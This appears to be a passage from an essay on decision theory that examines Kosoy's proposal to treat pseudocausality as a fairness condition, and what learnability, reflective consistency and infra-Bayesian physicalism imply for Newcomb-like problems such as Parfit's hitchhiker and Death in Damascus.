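Defenders of functional decision theory usually assume much more than that the predictor ignores the agent's reasoning. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* lists the standard assumptions, including that the agent knows everything about the situation in advance. Kosoy thinks this assumption leaves out the most important part of the problem, and proposes making pseudocausality part of the fairness criterion. As she explained on AXRP, a fair environment may then punish an agent for what it will do later, or for what it would have done if a coin had landed the other way, but not for what it would do in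 a situation that has probability zero.

Her main argument is that agents can't learn without this restriction, because a learner has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. The restriction also seems to be a minor limitation in practice, since real predictors make mistakes and the noisy full-box-dependent version is pseudocausal.

But pseudocausality and learnability don't coincide. A learner that tries whole policies can learn to solve the full-box-dependent version, while the secret-policy game can satisfy Condition P and still take far too long to learn. If fairness means that an agent could learn to do well, pseudocausality is at best a rough guide to it.

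The restriction also excludes a problem that many people find more natural than Newcomb's. In Derek Parfit's puzzle, a man stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver once they reach town. The driver can read his face and takes him only if he really would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a success of their theory that agents who follow it get the ride. But if the driver wrongly distrusts an honest man, the man stays in the desert and has no chance to prove the driver wrong. The worst case in $M_\nu$ is therefore death whether the man's policy is to keep the promise or break it.

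Kosoy could reply that a real driver sometimes picks up a passenger he distrusts, which makes the problem pseudocausal. But this doesn't help in a single episode, which is all that a man who dies in the desert gets. If the driver picks up such passengers 1% of the time, the worst-case loss is 0.99 for either policy, and keeping the promise becomes better only from the second episode on.

A further objection is that the condition draws a sharp line between problems that differ very little. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* lists implausible discontinuities among that theory's faults, and one can make a similar complaint here. The condition classes a predictor that errs once in a billion episodes as fair and one that never errs as unfair, though an agent would never notice the difference in its lifetime. The graded condition, x-pseudocausality, handles such cases better because $x$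 shrinks gradually with the error rate.

Kosoy left open the possibility of a fairness criterion weaker than pseudocausality but stronger than the one that defenders of UDT have in mind. Gelb's definition is a candidate, but it depends on the agent's losses, which is odd for a criterion of fairness. The same predictor, which bases its prediction on what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, is fair to an agent that wants the million and unfair to one that would rather leave without it.

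### Updating and reflective consistency

If learnability comes first, agents have to give up reflective consistency. Yudkowsky calls an agent *reflectively inconsistent* if it wishes it had a different decision algorithm. A causal agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor tomorrow is inconsistent in this sense, because it would earn more by rewriting itself as a one-boxer before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that functional decision theorists never wish this in fair problems.

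Ordinary updating often makes an agent reflectively inconsistent. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a Bayesian agent refuses to pay after seeing heads, although it would have committed to paying beforehand. According to Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant considers reflective consistency so important that it should take priority over Bayesian updating when the two conflict.

Kosoy agrees about the conflict but wants a compromise. The infra-Bayesian update is one, since it discards the branches that didn't occur but keeps a record of their losses. In problems that aren't pseudocausal, she would sacrifice reflective consistency for learning. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* similarly holds that consistency is a useful standard for rational agents but can conflict with learning at extremes such as UDT.

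Suppose that, under an agent's model of a game, its reward depends on a promise to leave $1,000 behind every day after seeing evidence that the model is wrong. The agent then sees such evidence. If its prior gave the model enough weight, an agent that puts consistency first will leave the money behind for the rest of its life, while an agent that puts learning first will take it. But if the model was right and a predictor can foresee that the agent that puts learning first will take the money, that agent never gets the reward.

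The sacrifice can be large. In full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb, an agent that always takes both boxes earns $999,000 less per episode than one that takes only one box when it sees a full one. But if the two-boxing agent plans with $M_\nu$ alone, it expects an empty box in the worst case, whatever it would do with a full one. It therefore wouldn't pay even a dollar for a device that bound it to take only one box, while a designer who knew the predictor's rule would pay hundreds of thousands. The agent is reflectively consistent, but only because its model leaves out the possibility that committing to take one box would get the box filled.

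This favours Chris Leong's demand that learning agents should handle the hard cases too, at least when each prediction covers only one episode and the agent can test the predictor's rule with little loss. In a single endless run, Leong's demand is harder to meet and the case for Kosoy's compromise is stronger.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy at first thought that a related theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, supported her case for treating pseudocausality as a condition of fairness. Its hypotheses describe the universe, including the computations that take place there, from outside the agent. She later concluded that a physicalist agent would take one box in a straightforward version of the repeated full-box-dependent problem, so pseudocausality is not quite the right condition for this theory.

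She gave no proof, but the claim has a natural explanation. The predictor has to work out what the agent's program does on seeing a full box. That calculation takes place somewhere in the universe even if the agent never sees a full box, so a hypothesis about the universe can include it.

The physicalist agent still departs from updateless choice in more complicated cases, and Kosoy described two. In the first, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. The predictor fills the box if and only if the agent would take one box after pressing A and would also take one box after pressing B. The agent may not randomise. If it presses A, its winnings are:

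| After pressing A | After pressing B, it would take | Opaque box | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| one box | both boxes | empty | $0 |
| both boxes | one box | empty | $1,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | empty | $1,000 |

An updateless agent resolves to take one box whichever button it presses, and wins the million. The physicalist agent might take both. It intends to press A, and Kosoy explains that it would regard an agent that pressed B as not really itself, and so as unpredictable. Because the physicalist agent plans for the worst case, it must allow that this other agent would take both boxes, which would leave the opaque box empty. The physicalist agent would then get nothing if it took one box and $1,000 if it took both.

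An agent that plans with $M_\nu$ reaches the same answer if it can see which button it pressed. The predictor may wrongly expect it to take both boxes after B, and an agent that always presses A can't refute this. Physicalism therefore helps when the prediction is about what the agent would do if it *saw* something else, but may not when it is about what the agent would do if it had *done* something else. A learner that tried whole policies could still find the answer, since there are only eight.

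Kosoy's second example adds the two buttons to the game with the red and green light. Like other learners, the physicalist may depart from updateless choice in this game because a green light would make it revise its assumptions.

### One encounter or many

A two-boxer can accept all of learning theory's results on repeated problems and still take both boxes in a single encounter. How strongly those results count against two-boxing there depends on why the learner comes to one-box.

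A causal agent may one-box to protect its reputation. If the predictor judges the agent by its past choices, giving up $1,000 today is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finding $1,000,000 in the box next time by more than 0.1 percentage points. Yudkowsky points out that this reason is fragile. In a game of five rounds, the causal agent has no reputation to protect in the fifth, so it takes both boxes. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty whatever happened before, which removes the reason to one-box in the fourth round, and so on back to the first.

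The infra-Bayesian results don't rely on reputation, because each episode of a Newcombian problem has its own prediction, which concerns only the policy for that episode. A causal agent that knows this takes both boxes in every episode. The learner takes one box because its experience supports a model in which one-boxing pays more, and this holds in the last episode as much as in the first. A two-boxer therefore can't dismiss the result as an effect of future rewards.

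The two-boxer has a better reply in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which argues that when the contents are visible, taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 more, even though nearly everyone who irrationally takes one ends up with a million. The causal decision theorist knew from the start that one-boxers end up richer. A thousand more episodes only confirm this, and don't show what a given agent would have received by choosing differently with the same money in the box.

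Some learners can compare the two acts under the same prediction. If the predictor reads only the agent's probabilities, its prediction doesn't depend on which act the agent then takes, so the learner observes that two-boxing earns more, even though one-boxing policies earn more than two-boxing policies. Experience can therefore support either one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on whether the learner compares policies or acts. The learner can't determine from experience which comparison a rational agent should make.

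An infra-Bayesian agent can take one box without any experience of the problem. Suppose it meets the predictor once and gives weight $w$ to the model $M_\nu$. Its other hypothesis, with weight $1-w$, is that the contents are unknown and don't depend on its choice. Let $1,000,000 or more have a loss of 0, $1,000 a loss of 0.999 and nothing a loss of 1. One-boxing has an expected loss of 0 under the first hypothesis and a worst-case loss of 1 under the second, so its weighted loss is $1-w$. Two-boxing has a worst-case loss of 0.999 under both. The agent therefore takes one box if $w$ is above 0.001. A causal agent takes both boxes at any weight, because it compares the two acts with the contents held fixed.

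Yudkowsky and Soares give an argument against causal decision theory that doesn't rely on repeated play or on comparing how much different agents win. In their version of Death in Damascus, an agent gains $1,000,000 if it avoids Death, and it can pay $1 for a coin that Death can't predict. If the agent lets the coin choose the city, it survives with probability 1/2. If it chooses the city itself, Death predicts the choice and the agent dies.

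A causal agent nevertheless refuses the coin. If it thinks Death is in Aleppo with probability $q$, it calculates a $q$ chance of surviving if it stays in Damascus and a $1-q$ chance if it flees to Aleppo. One of these is at least 1/2, so the coin seems worthless, even though the agent also believes that it will die wherever it chooses to go. An infra-Bayesian agent whose model includes Death's predictions buys the coin, because its worst-case probability of death is 1 if it picks either city and 1/2 if it uses the coin. A two-boxer who would also pay the dollar has to explain why the agent should take Death's foresight into account here but ignore the predictor's in Newcomb's problem.
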